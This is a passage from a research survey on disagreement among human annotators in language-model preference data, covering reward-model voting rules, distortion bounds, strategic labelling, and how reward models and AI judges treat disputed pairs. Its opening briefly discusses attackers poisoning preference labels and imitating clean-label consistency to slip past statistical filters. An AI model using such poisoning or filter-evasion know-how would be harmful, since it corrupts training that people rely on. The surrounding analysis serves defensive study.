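The case for correcting poisoned labels is even stronger, because an attacker who inserts them isn't reporting a preference. Statistical filters offer only partial protection. In their work on optimal transport, Pan and colleagues rely on clean labels being more consistent with similar examples than noisy labels are, and they acknowledge that an attacker could imitate this consistency. An annotator who honestly reports an unusual preference wouldn't try to imitate it, so a filter might remove that annotator's labels more easily than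 the attacker's.

For questions of taste, a developer can still correct for slips by measuring them directly, using repeated questions and items with known answers. This gives only a rough value for e, because people slip more on some pairs than on others, but the value will usually be well below the rate of disagreement.

A developer may also decide that the assistant should have one default style and remove the labels that favor other styles. PrefCleanBench suggests that this can produce a model that other models score more highly, and perhaps one that most users like better. But removing those labels is a decision to follow the majority, and the developer should describe it that way instead of calling the minority's labels errors.

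Developers can measure the mistakes of any filter they use. Yeh and Li call for a benchmark with partly verified labels, which would let researchers count the good labels each method discards. For matters of taste, researchers could follow the VariErr procedure and ask the original annotators to look again at a sample of the removed pairs. If most annotators stand by their labels, the filter is removing opinions rather than errors.

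## Whose preferences does a single reward model represent?

Training merges disputed labels into one score per response, so the disagreement is lost even if those labels stay in the dataset. The merged scores may not match anyone's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the standard reward model as representing the tastes of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose values best explain everybody's choices.

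### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't included in the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity. The task can also be hidden context, since a reward model trained on both the helpfulness and the harmfulness labels in Anthropic's dataset has no input showing which of the two an annotator was judging. The term covers mistakes, such as momentary lapses of judgment, as well as differences in taste.

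Developers can include some of this context in the reward model's input. If a prompt says that the user wants a quick answer, for example, the model can learn to score short responses higher for that prompt. The model has to average over any context that its input leaves out, and the loss function determines how.

### The voting rule inside the loss function

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Here, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response:

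Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to X) over the other responses X

For one pair, the slope of the loss with respect to a response's score is its predicted chance of winning minus its observed share of wins. Each response has one score, which appears in all of its comparisons. At the lowest loss, the slopes for that score add up to zero, so the response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average observed share of wins. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted average, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by the observed average.

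In the earlier example with two groups of annotators, A won 70% of the pooled votes against B, B won 70% against C, and A won about 74% against C. No set of scores can match all three rates. The best-fitting scores predict 66%, 66% and 79%. Every prediction is wrong, but A's average predicted chance of winning is 72%, exactly as in the votes.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind this result to the mathematician Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and the paper describes cases where a model restricted in this way gives the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, responses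 are instead ranked by how many others they beat, whatever the margin, which is known as the Copeland rule.

### A mild majority and a minority with much at stake

With only two responses, each one's Borda count is its share of the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less.

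Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income and lose 1 point of utility (the value a person gets from a response) when the assistant mentions the grant. The other 20% gain 20 points. The average effect of mentioning it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

The vote is still 80–20 against the grant information, and the reward model scores it 1.39 points below the alternative. The labels contain no mistakes, and collecting more from the same customers would only confirm the result.

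A reward model can rank options incorrectly even when most people prefer the one with the highest average utility. In another of their examples, A is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 points to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C with 90% of the vote, which raises B's average chance of winning to 65%, against 60% for A, so the reward model ranks B first.

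Siththaranjan and colleagues also show when the ranking does match average utility. Each person's utility for a response is the average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the two rankings agree for most ordinary distributions, such as a bell curve. This would fit annotators who all misjudge responses to about the same degree, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, because opinions vary much more about the grant information than about ordinary advice.

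### A winner that nobody strongly wants

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally large groups value short, medium and long summaries differently, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

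When people compare medium with short, groups 1 and 3 each choose medium 73% of the time because they value it one point more than short. Group 2 values medium three points less than short and chooses it only 5% of the time. Across the three groups, medium is chosen 50.3% of the time on average. It does equally well against long, where group 1 chooses it 5% of the time and groups 2 and 3 choose it 73% of the time. Short and long split the vote evenly. Medium therefore gets the highest score, although it has the lowest average reward and only group 3 likes it best, by a single point.

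This happens because the formula gives strong preferences less than proportional weight. A one-point preference raises a person's probability of choosing the preferred option 23 percentage points above 50%. A three-point preference raises it 45 percentage points, less than twice as much. Two people with one-point preferences therefore slightly outweigh one person with an opposing three-point preference.

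Medium's lead is tiny, though, with a score gap of about 0.013. With β = 0.1 in the formula for training the assistant, this gap multiplies the odds of writing a medium summary instead of a short one by only 1.14. Training on the average rewards would have multiplied the odds of writing a short summary instead of a medium one by 28. In this example, the reward model's slightly higher score for medium summaries does less harm than its failure to reflect how much two of the groups want something else.

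### Rankings that depend on what people compared

A response's average chance of winning depends on its opponents. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups value three responses like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

B narrowly beats A, with 50.2% of the vote. But A gets 57% against C while B gets only 52%, so comparisons with C raise A's score relative to B's. Suppose the developer draws A and B equally often for comparison. If C makes up 2% of the draws, B gets the higher score, and if C makes up 4%, A does. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more labels wouldn't change this because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

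To see whether this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated each group's rewards from its answers. For 306 questions (20%), some change in how often each option was compared would alter the ranking, and for 136 it would alter the winner. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the draws from one set of options to another was enough. The effect can therefore occur without contrived preferences, but because these are survey answers rather than chatbot responses, the figures don't measure how common it is in preference data.

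Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others. Language models make this problem more likely because they often produce several versions of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but the developer then has to choose how to measure similarity.

### Why unlimited anonymous labels aren't enough

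A better formula can't solve the whole problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Their proof needs only two responses. A is worth 0 to everyone, and there are two possible populations:

- In one population, B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1.
- In the other population, B is worth 1 to half of the people and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1.

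If people always choose the option they value more, the votes between A and B split 50–50 in both populations. A developer who sees only the votes must rank A and B the same way for both populations, so the ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

Random choice doesn't remove the difficulty, although it reveals something about the strength of preferences. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model, 20% of them value B 6 points above A, and 80% value B 0.51 points below A. The vote splits 50–50, and B's average advantage is 0.79. If everyone's preferences were reversed, the vote would still split 50–50, but B's average advantage would be −0.79. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to a broad class of choice models. Halpern and colleagues note an exception. Vote shares would reveal the average if the chance of choosing B rose linearly with its advantage, but the Bradley-Terry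 curve isn't linear.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices also hide how many people have no preference. Even in an 80–20 vote, 40% of people could have no preference, since their random clicks would add 20 percentage points to each side.

### What a little annotator information buys

Knowing that two labels came from the same person already helps. Saravanan and colleagues code the two choices as +1 and −1 and define lasting disagreement as the variance, between people, of each person's average answer. They prove that

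lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

For crowd A, which shares one taste but makes random mistakes, both rates are 32%, so lasting disagreement is zero. For crowd B, which has two opposite tastes, the rates are 32% and zero, so lasting disagreement is 0.64. The formula assumes that people don't repeat their first answer from memory. It also can't measure how many people have no preference, because that requires giving them an option to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues checked all this only on synthetic data.

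Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO. The standard method treats the pooled vote as if it came from one person with the average reward. Their correction adds a term for how much people vary:

pooled share ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap between people

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and σ″ measures how sharply it bends. For medium against short summaries, the average gap is −0.33 and the variance is 3.56. The correction raises the formula's prediction of medium's vote share from 41.7% to 48.9%, much closer to the true 50.3%. This is still not enough, because a model fitted this way would still put medium slightly ahead. In a synthetic test, Shirali and colleagues found that a stronger correction than the theory suggests worked better.

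With a label from every group on every pair, a developer can recover the average reward exactly, though at a high price. The trick is to keep only the pairs on which all the groups agree. When groups choose independently, the odds of unanimous agreement on one response instead of the other are the product of the groups' individual odds. For medium against short, that gives

e^1 × e^(−3) × e^1 = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

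The exponent, −1, is three times the average gap, so dividing it by the number of groups gives the average. But the three groups agree only about 9% of the time, and the method discards the other 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that is guaranteed to find the average must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. A developer can avoid discarding this data by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores.

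The researchers also tried the unanimous-label method on Anthropic's prompts, with labels from three simulated groups that preferred different response lengths. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the researchers redrew the simulated labels until the groups agreed, which a developer couldn't do with real annotators.

Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding options. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population, under certain assumptions about how rewards depend on a response's features. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise points to feedback with three possible answers instead of two.

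### How much average utility can a method lose?

Since no method can always find the best response, Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the result can get. They measure this by distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 2 means users could get half the average utility that a perfectly informed developer could have given them.

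Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person prefers A to B with probability σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B)). The number k measures how reliably people choose what they value. If they pick their worst response over their best only 1% of the time, k is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)) ≈ 2.34

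The proof relies on a population much like the college applicants. Suppose 1% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. The remaining 99% get nothing from A and about 0.0043 from each of the others. With these utilities, every pair splits 50–50, so no method can identify A. But A's average utility is 0.01, about 2.34 times that of any other response. When there are many responses, a method will almost always choose one other than A.

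How close a method comes to this limit depends on its design:

| Method | Without a penalty for leaving the starting model | With a limit on leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34 and at most 5.5 when k is 4.6; at least about k when k is large | Can grow exponentially with k, or without limit |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 when k is 4.6; about k/2 when k is large | The same |

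Instead of giving each response a single score, Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat, on average, in a head-to-head vote. If response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the mix includes all three.

RLHF's worst results come from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the assistant can give. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where nearly all the comparisons involve a response C that the starting model almost never writes. The assistant has to stay close to the starting model, so in effect it can choose only between two other responses, A and B. But the scores for A and B mostly reflect how each fares against C. B gets the higher score because a tiny minority loves it, although A is worth far more on average. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared responses come from the starting model, a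 more ordinary way to collect data. The unlimited case requires developers to select the two responses in a pair together rather than independently.

The guarantee for Nash learning covers only the worst case. In the summary example, medium summaries beat both short and long ones in a direct vote, so Nash learning without a penalty would produce only medium summaries, as RLHF would. The loss is modest for both, with a ratio of 1.33 / 1 = 1.33.

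An assistant can do better if it knows something about the user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the optimal distortion bound within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. The benefit depends on how much a group's members have in common. If membership is unrelated to taste, the worst-case bound is no better than before.

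### Reasons to misreport a preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators, like voters under the Borda count, can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose 100 people compare three responses. Fifty-five rank them short, medium, long, and 45 rank them medium, short, long. Short beats medium with 55% and long with 100%, an average of 77.5%. Medium's average is 72.5%, so short wins. If the 45 falsely rank long above short, short's average falls to 55% and medium wins.

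Now suppose the 45 lie only about long and short, claiming to prefer long. Short's average falls to 55%, and medium wins with 72.5%. If the other 55 respond by claiming to prefer long to medium, short wins again with 55%, but long comes second with 50%. A reward model trained on these labels would rank long, everyone's least favourite response, above medium.

Paid contractors have little reason to label strategically, since they rarely know what others prefer and rarely use the finished assistant for anything that matters to them. Users who give feedback on a product they depend on have more reason, and so do organised groups. A strategic label is an error under the own-preference standard, but repeat tests would probably miss it because a person following a strategy answers consistently.

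*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get an assistant that better fits their values by misreporting those values. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports that the same line of work proposes an approximately strategyproof method, the Median-of-MLEs. It estimates each annotator's values separately and takes the median, which limits how far one extreme report can move the result. The method requires knowing which annotator gave each label.

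### Is average utility the right goal?

Most of these criticisms assume that the assistant should maximise average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts this goal because it maximises the total benefit to users. Shirali and colleagues argue that because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, it shouldn't change how responses are ranked either. They prove that only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this condition, and equal weights, which give the average, are the natural default. Multiplying people's rewards together, for example, favours responses that leave nobody badly off, but adding a constant to one person's rewards can change which response ranks first.

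Average utility gives the most influence to the people with the strongest preferences. This helps when they are students who need a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous in other cases. If 10% of users badly wanted the assistant to insult their opponents and the rest only mildly objected, average utility could favour the insults.

Labels also probably can't measure how much each person has to gain. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large reward gap means only that a person chooses consistently. Someone who always picks the shorter response has a large gap even if length matters little to them, while a student who clicks carelessly has a small one even if the grant would decide whether they can afford college. Averaging these rewards therefore gives more weight to people who choose consistently, who may not be the ones with the most at stake.

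Borda count is a reasonable choice here because it limits how much the strength of any one person's preferences can count. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those that please some people and offend others. Medium summaries fit this description, since every group gets something from them, whereas a short summary is worth nothing to two of the three groups. Some blandness may be acceptable in a single assistant that serves everyone, although the usual complaint about such a rule is that it rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues themselves say that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

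That defence works better for elections, where the list of candidates is fixed, than for preference data. The responses being compared are whatever the model happened to generate, and sampling a third response a few more times can reverse the order of the other two. A developer who wants to favour compromise can make a good case for Borda count, but should also decide which responses to include and how often each should appear.

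## Do reward models and AI judges notice when people disagree?

The gap between two responses' scores could show how much people disagree, though not who disagrees. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry model should give the popular response a close to 100% probability of being preferred when all annotators agree, and at most 75% when one of four dissents. Zhang and colleagues tested trained reward models and found that they mostly don't do this.

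### Confidence on agreed and disputed pairs

The researchers used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to train reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with one version trained on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. They then recorded each model's confidence on at least 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to the response it scored higher, so it is always at least 50%.

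| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging preferences | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

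On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. The model trained on all the labels was less confident about both, and its confidence was almost the same for each. On HelpSteer2, confidence was three or four points lower on diverging pairs. All four models were clearly less confident about ties, so they had learned something about when two responses are equally good, but little about when people disagree.

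The majority-label model was overconfident. Across all the MultiPref test pairs, its average confidence was 76%, but it matched only 66% of the annotators' labels. The all-labels model had an average confidence of 65% and matched 65%, so it was about right overall. Its 66% confidence on diverging pairs was also reasonable, but it was about as confident on pairs where nobody dissented. It was like a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

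### Using the score gap as a detector

A developer could still try to find diverging pairs by looking for small score gaps. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well this works. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Suppose two diverging pairs have gaps of 0.2 and 1.5, and two agreed pairs have gaps of 0.9 and 2.0. The diverging pair has the smaller gap in three of the four possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

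The majority-label models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. The all-labels models scored 0.438 and 0.489. With this many test pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 0.42 and 0.58, so none of these results differs clearly from chance.

Larger reward models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.494, and Nemotron, with 70 billion, scored 0.400. Nemotron's low score is unlikely to be due to chance. The model apparently tended to give larger score gaps to diverging pairs, perhaps because length and formatting, which often divide people, also strongly affect its scores. Distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores, scored 0.55 to 0.65. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that such a model's predictions had several peaks more often when HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed more.

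### AI judges pick a winner

Developers often compare assistants by asking an AI judge which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the same groups of pairs, with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and counted how often it chose a winner instead of a tie.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
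| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge behaved much like the reward models. It called more ties on pairs where people did, but on MultiPref it chose a winner as often on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. The seven-point drop on HelpSteer2 could be due to chance, and it disappears on the pairs with significant preferences on both sides. The MultiPref groups are small too, so a true difference of ten points in either direction would fit the data.

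Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would label diverging pairs as ties, which is debatable. If three annotators prefer response A and one prefers B, a judge asked for the better response can reasonably choose A. A tie would also hide the split, since people call ties when they find two responses equally good. A judge that estimated that about 70% of people would prefer A would be more useful than one that answered only "A" or "tie".

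The instructions explain part of this behaviour. One judge prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) allows a tie only if the responses are "truly indistinguishable in quality". The long and short necklace responses are easy to tell apart, so a judge following this instruction would probably pick a winner. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that judges did always return a tie when two answers were identical.

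### Which side judges take

On disputed MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the judge preferred a response that complied with the request about 68% of the time. When both responses refused, it favoured the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77%), prescribed another solution (74%), or criticised the user's request or values (65%). A refusal that plainly said the model could not comply lost 71% of the time.

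Zhang and colleagues call these preferences biases. The word is fair if both policies are equally valid, but the percentages alone don't show that the judge departed from human opinion, because most annotators may have preferred the same responses.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared AI judges with human users. The judges rated refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than users did, but there was no such difference for technical refusals, such as a model saying that it lacks real-time data. Judges can still prefer compliance overall while being more favourable to refusals than users are. For example, if users chose the complying response 80% of the time and judges chose it 68% of the time, both would favour compliance, but the judges would choose refusals more often.

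Zhang and colleagues took their ambiguous prompts from the underspecified requests in CoCoNot, a dataset for testing when models should comply. A judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations, and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant.

### What this costs a cautious assistant

An assistant may have a consistent policy of refusing whenever some users would object, or of asking a question when a prompt is unclear. If the judge always prefers the opposite policy, the assistant loses points on exactly the prompts where people disagree. A developer who trains for a higher score would learn to drop the policy, whatever users think of it.

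Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts scored by an AI judge. They ran a distributional reward model on answers from five leading assistants. For each answer, they multiplied the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest ratings, then averaged the products across the five answers to each prompt. They read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, the top 5% of the benchmark.

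Twenty-one of the 50 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, one model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other model's response five times. The first result is fairly solid, since 21 out of 21 would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 87%. The second is weak, because a judge with no preference would have about an 11% chance of rejecting the clarifying response at least five times out of six.

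The effect on a total score may be modest. WildBench has about 1,000 prompts, so losing all 21 refusal comparisons instead of half would lower an assistant's win rate by about one percentage point. That could still change the ranking of closely matched models. The researchers also searched only the top 5%.

They recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks or scoring them separately. Scoring them separately seems better, because removing them also removes evidence about how an assistant handles disputes.

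Another solution is to let the conversation continue. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge model first classifies the assistant's reply as a question or a final answer. If the reply is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only the information requested. If it is a final answer, the judge grades it against the complete question. The assistant isn't penalized just for asking, but the method needs a complete question that is hidden from the assistant and has a known answer. For the necklace prompt, the benchmark's designers would have to decide what the simulated user wants.

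Some evidence suggests that newer judges penalise clarifying questions less. In *CLAIM* (2026), both GPT-5 and human judges generally favoured a system built to ask for clarification. However, some of the competing systems also asked questions, so the test partly measured which system asked better ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. This may be because evaluations rewarded direct answers, although other causes are possible.

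### How benchmarks for reward models treat contested pairs

Most benchmarks avoid disagreement by testing only pairs of responses with a winner. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes how the original RewardBench gives each prompt one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, based on the judgments of humans or a strong model such as GPT-4. A reward model gets a point for scoring the chosen response higher, but it can't get credit for recognising that people would disagree about the pair.

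In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three incorrect ones. They chose tests of accuracy over preference labels partly because such labels are subjective. They checked every safety question by hand and kept the questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices make the scores easier to interpret, but a high score is little evidence of how well a reward model handles contested requests.

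They also added 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be wider than the spread among the correct ones. If a model gives red 5, green 4 and brown 1, it passes, because the correct answers are 1 point apart and the wrong answer is 3 points below the lower of them. If green's score fell to 2, the order would still be right, but the model would fail the second requirement because red would be 3 points above green, and green only 1 point above brown.

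The best score on these prompts among the leading models was 90.6 out of 100. This is good evidence that a model can avoid arbitrary preferences between correct answers, but it isn't evidence that the model recognises disagreement, because people agree that green is an acceptable answer to a request for a colour of the rainbow.

Later studies often leave out cases without a single clear answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded the prompts with several correct answers because they did not fit its evaluation. *DualEval* (2026) checked its reward models only on pairs with a decisive human winner. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, but acknowledges that subjective tasks may instead need a distribution of judgments as the target.

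Two benchmarks handle differences in taste by supplying the missing context. *RMGAP* (2026) has four responses in different styles for each item, and three differently worded prompts for each style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) defines the better response by one user's needs. Both test whether a reward model can follow a known preference, but an assistant that knows nothing about the user has to recognise that the user might prefer either response.

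*STABLEVAL* (2026) instead keeps the annotators' disagreement when it scores AI systems. One of its tests uses 6,712 judgments by 65 annotators, who could choose a winner or a tie.

### Can newer models predict a split?

A judge that picks a winner may also be able to estimate disagreement if asked. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and HelpSteer2's preferences. The models predicted disagreement better when they were asked what percentage of annotators would choose a label than when their answers to ten requests for the most likely label were counted. Repeated sampling predicted the majority label better.

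Even so, the predictions for HelpSteer2 were poor. The best correlation between the predicted and actual variance of each pair's labels was 0.23. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because four or five labels per pair give only a rough measure of disagreement.

On the most disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, those with a minority share between a third and a half, the best language model's estimate of the vote share was off by 18 percentage points on average. Guessing 50% every time would never be off by more than 17 points on these pairs.

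When given no examples, larger models were better at identifying which HelpSteer2 pairs would cause disagreement, but no better at estimating the split on the most disputed ones. Models trained to reason with rewards for verifiable answers, as in mathematics, did worse than comparable models without that training on disputed items across the five test sets, beating them in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases and found that the reasoning models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the other models took people's different backgrounds into account. Developers now use this training widely, so a judge that is better at mathematics may be no better at predicting disagreement.

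*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 25 human ratings per item to study open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. It reports that the scores of six leading reward models and four AI judges correlated less well with average human ratings where annotators disagreed. Some of this drop is unavoidable. When people split evenly between two responses, the average preference is close to zero, and the remaining differences between such pairs are largely sampling error, which no model could predict.

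Training can improve a judge's estimates. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced the typical error in a 9-billion-parameter judge's stated percentages from about 35 points to 28. But the "population" was Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the result shows only that one model can learn to predict another's simulated disagreement.

### A shared task on disagreement

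Researchers have also held competitions on predicting disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams predicted either the distribution of labels on each item or each annotator's label. The data covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, but not chatbot preferences.

On irony, the winning system's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that always gave the same answer. For individual annotators' labels, the winning system's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline significantly. Results on paraphrases and sentence pairs were much better, but the top systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the label.

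The best systems relied on examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning team found that these examples produced large gains, while demographics had a negligible effect. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, the second-placed team (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) also prompted language models to predict individual labels, then combined the predictions into a distribution. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so Leonardelli and colleagues caution that the competition did not test predictions for new people.

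### Where the 2024 results may be out of date

The finding about AI judges is the most likely to be out of date. It comes from one prompt and a 2024 judge, and newer models express uncertainty when the answer format allows it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch with an annotator was that the model chose this option while the annotator took a side. The models were also unsure about the same kinds of question as the annotators.

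Several AI judges together may reveal more about human disagreement than a single judge does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders on text classification. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some fall is expected because no model can agree with everyone on a disputed text. But the models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided people. A developer could therefore use disagreement between models to choose which items to send to several annotators, although this would miss disputes where the models all have the same preference.

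Other recent results are less encouraging. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models capture the emotion labels people choose but not the uncertainty in those labels. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. They were unanimous on only about 25% of items, and the AI judge matched the winning label much better where people agreed more. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on TikTok posts and found that the largest usually did best on questions with high human agreement, but often did worse than medium-sized ones on disputed questions.

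None of these studies repeats the original test by counting how often a current judge declares a winner on MultiPref's diverging pairs. Doing so would take little work because the individual labels are public.

There is less reason to expect a change in reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) still tests disputed preferences on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the two larger models that Zhang and colleagues tried were no better at detecting such preferences. A stronger model might learn to give disputed pairs smaller score gaps, but with only one score per response it still couldn't distinguish divided opinion from indifference.

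## Which training methods keep the disagreement, and what do they gain?

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to stop merging the labels before training. Developers can train on every annotator's label or on soft labels, and both options need only several votes per pair. Other methods change what the reward model outputs, and the most demanding ones require a record of who gave each label.

### Soft labels

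Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels (vote shares) with majority labels on three classification tasks. They measured the distance between predicted and actual vote shares by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. If people split 60–40 and the model gives the popular answer 95%, the divergence is

0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.05) ≈ 0.56

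| Task | Annotators per item | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| How polite is a text? | About 7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| What does an ambiguous picture show? | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

They report an average reduction of 32% in divergence, but in these figures only the pictures show a reduction that large. The other two are 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%. Training on soft labels directly minimises this divergence, so some reduction was almost guaranteed. It is more informative that accuracy didn't suffer.

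The evidence for reward models is more mixed. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* used MultiPref to train Bradley-Terry models with 3 billion parameters on either soft or majority labels. The soft-label model did better on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%), but worse on RewardBench, where each prompt has a designated winner (71.7% against 75.9%). Its probabilities on PPE-P were clearly better, with an average squared error of 0.236 against 0.295. Always answering "50%" would give an error of 0.25, which is lower than the majority-label model's.

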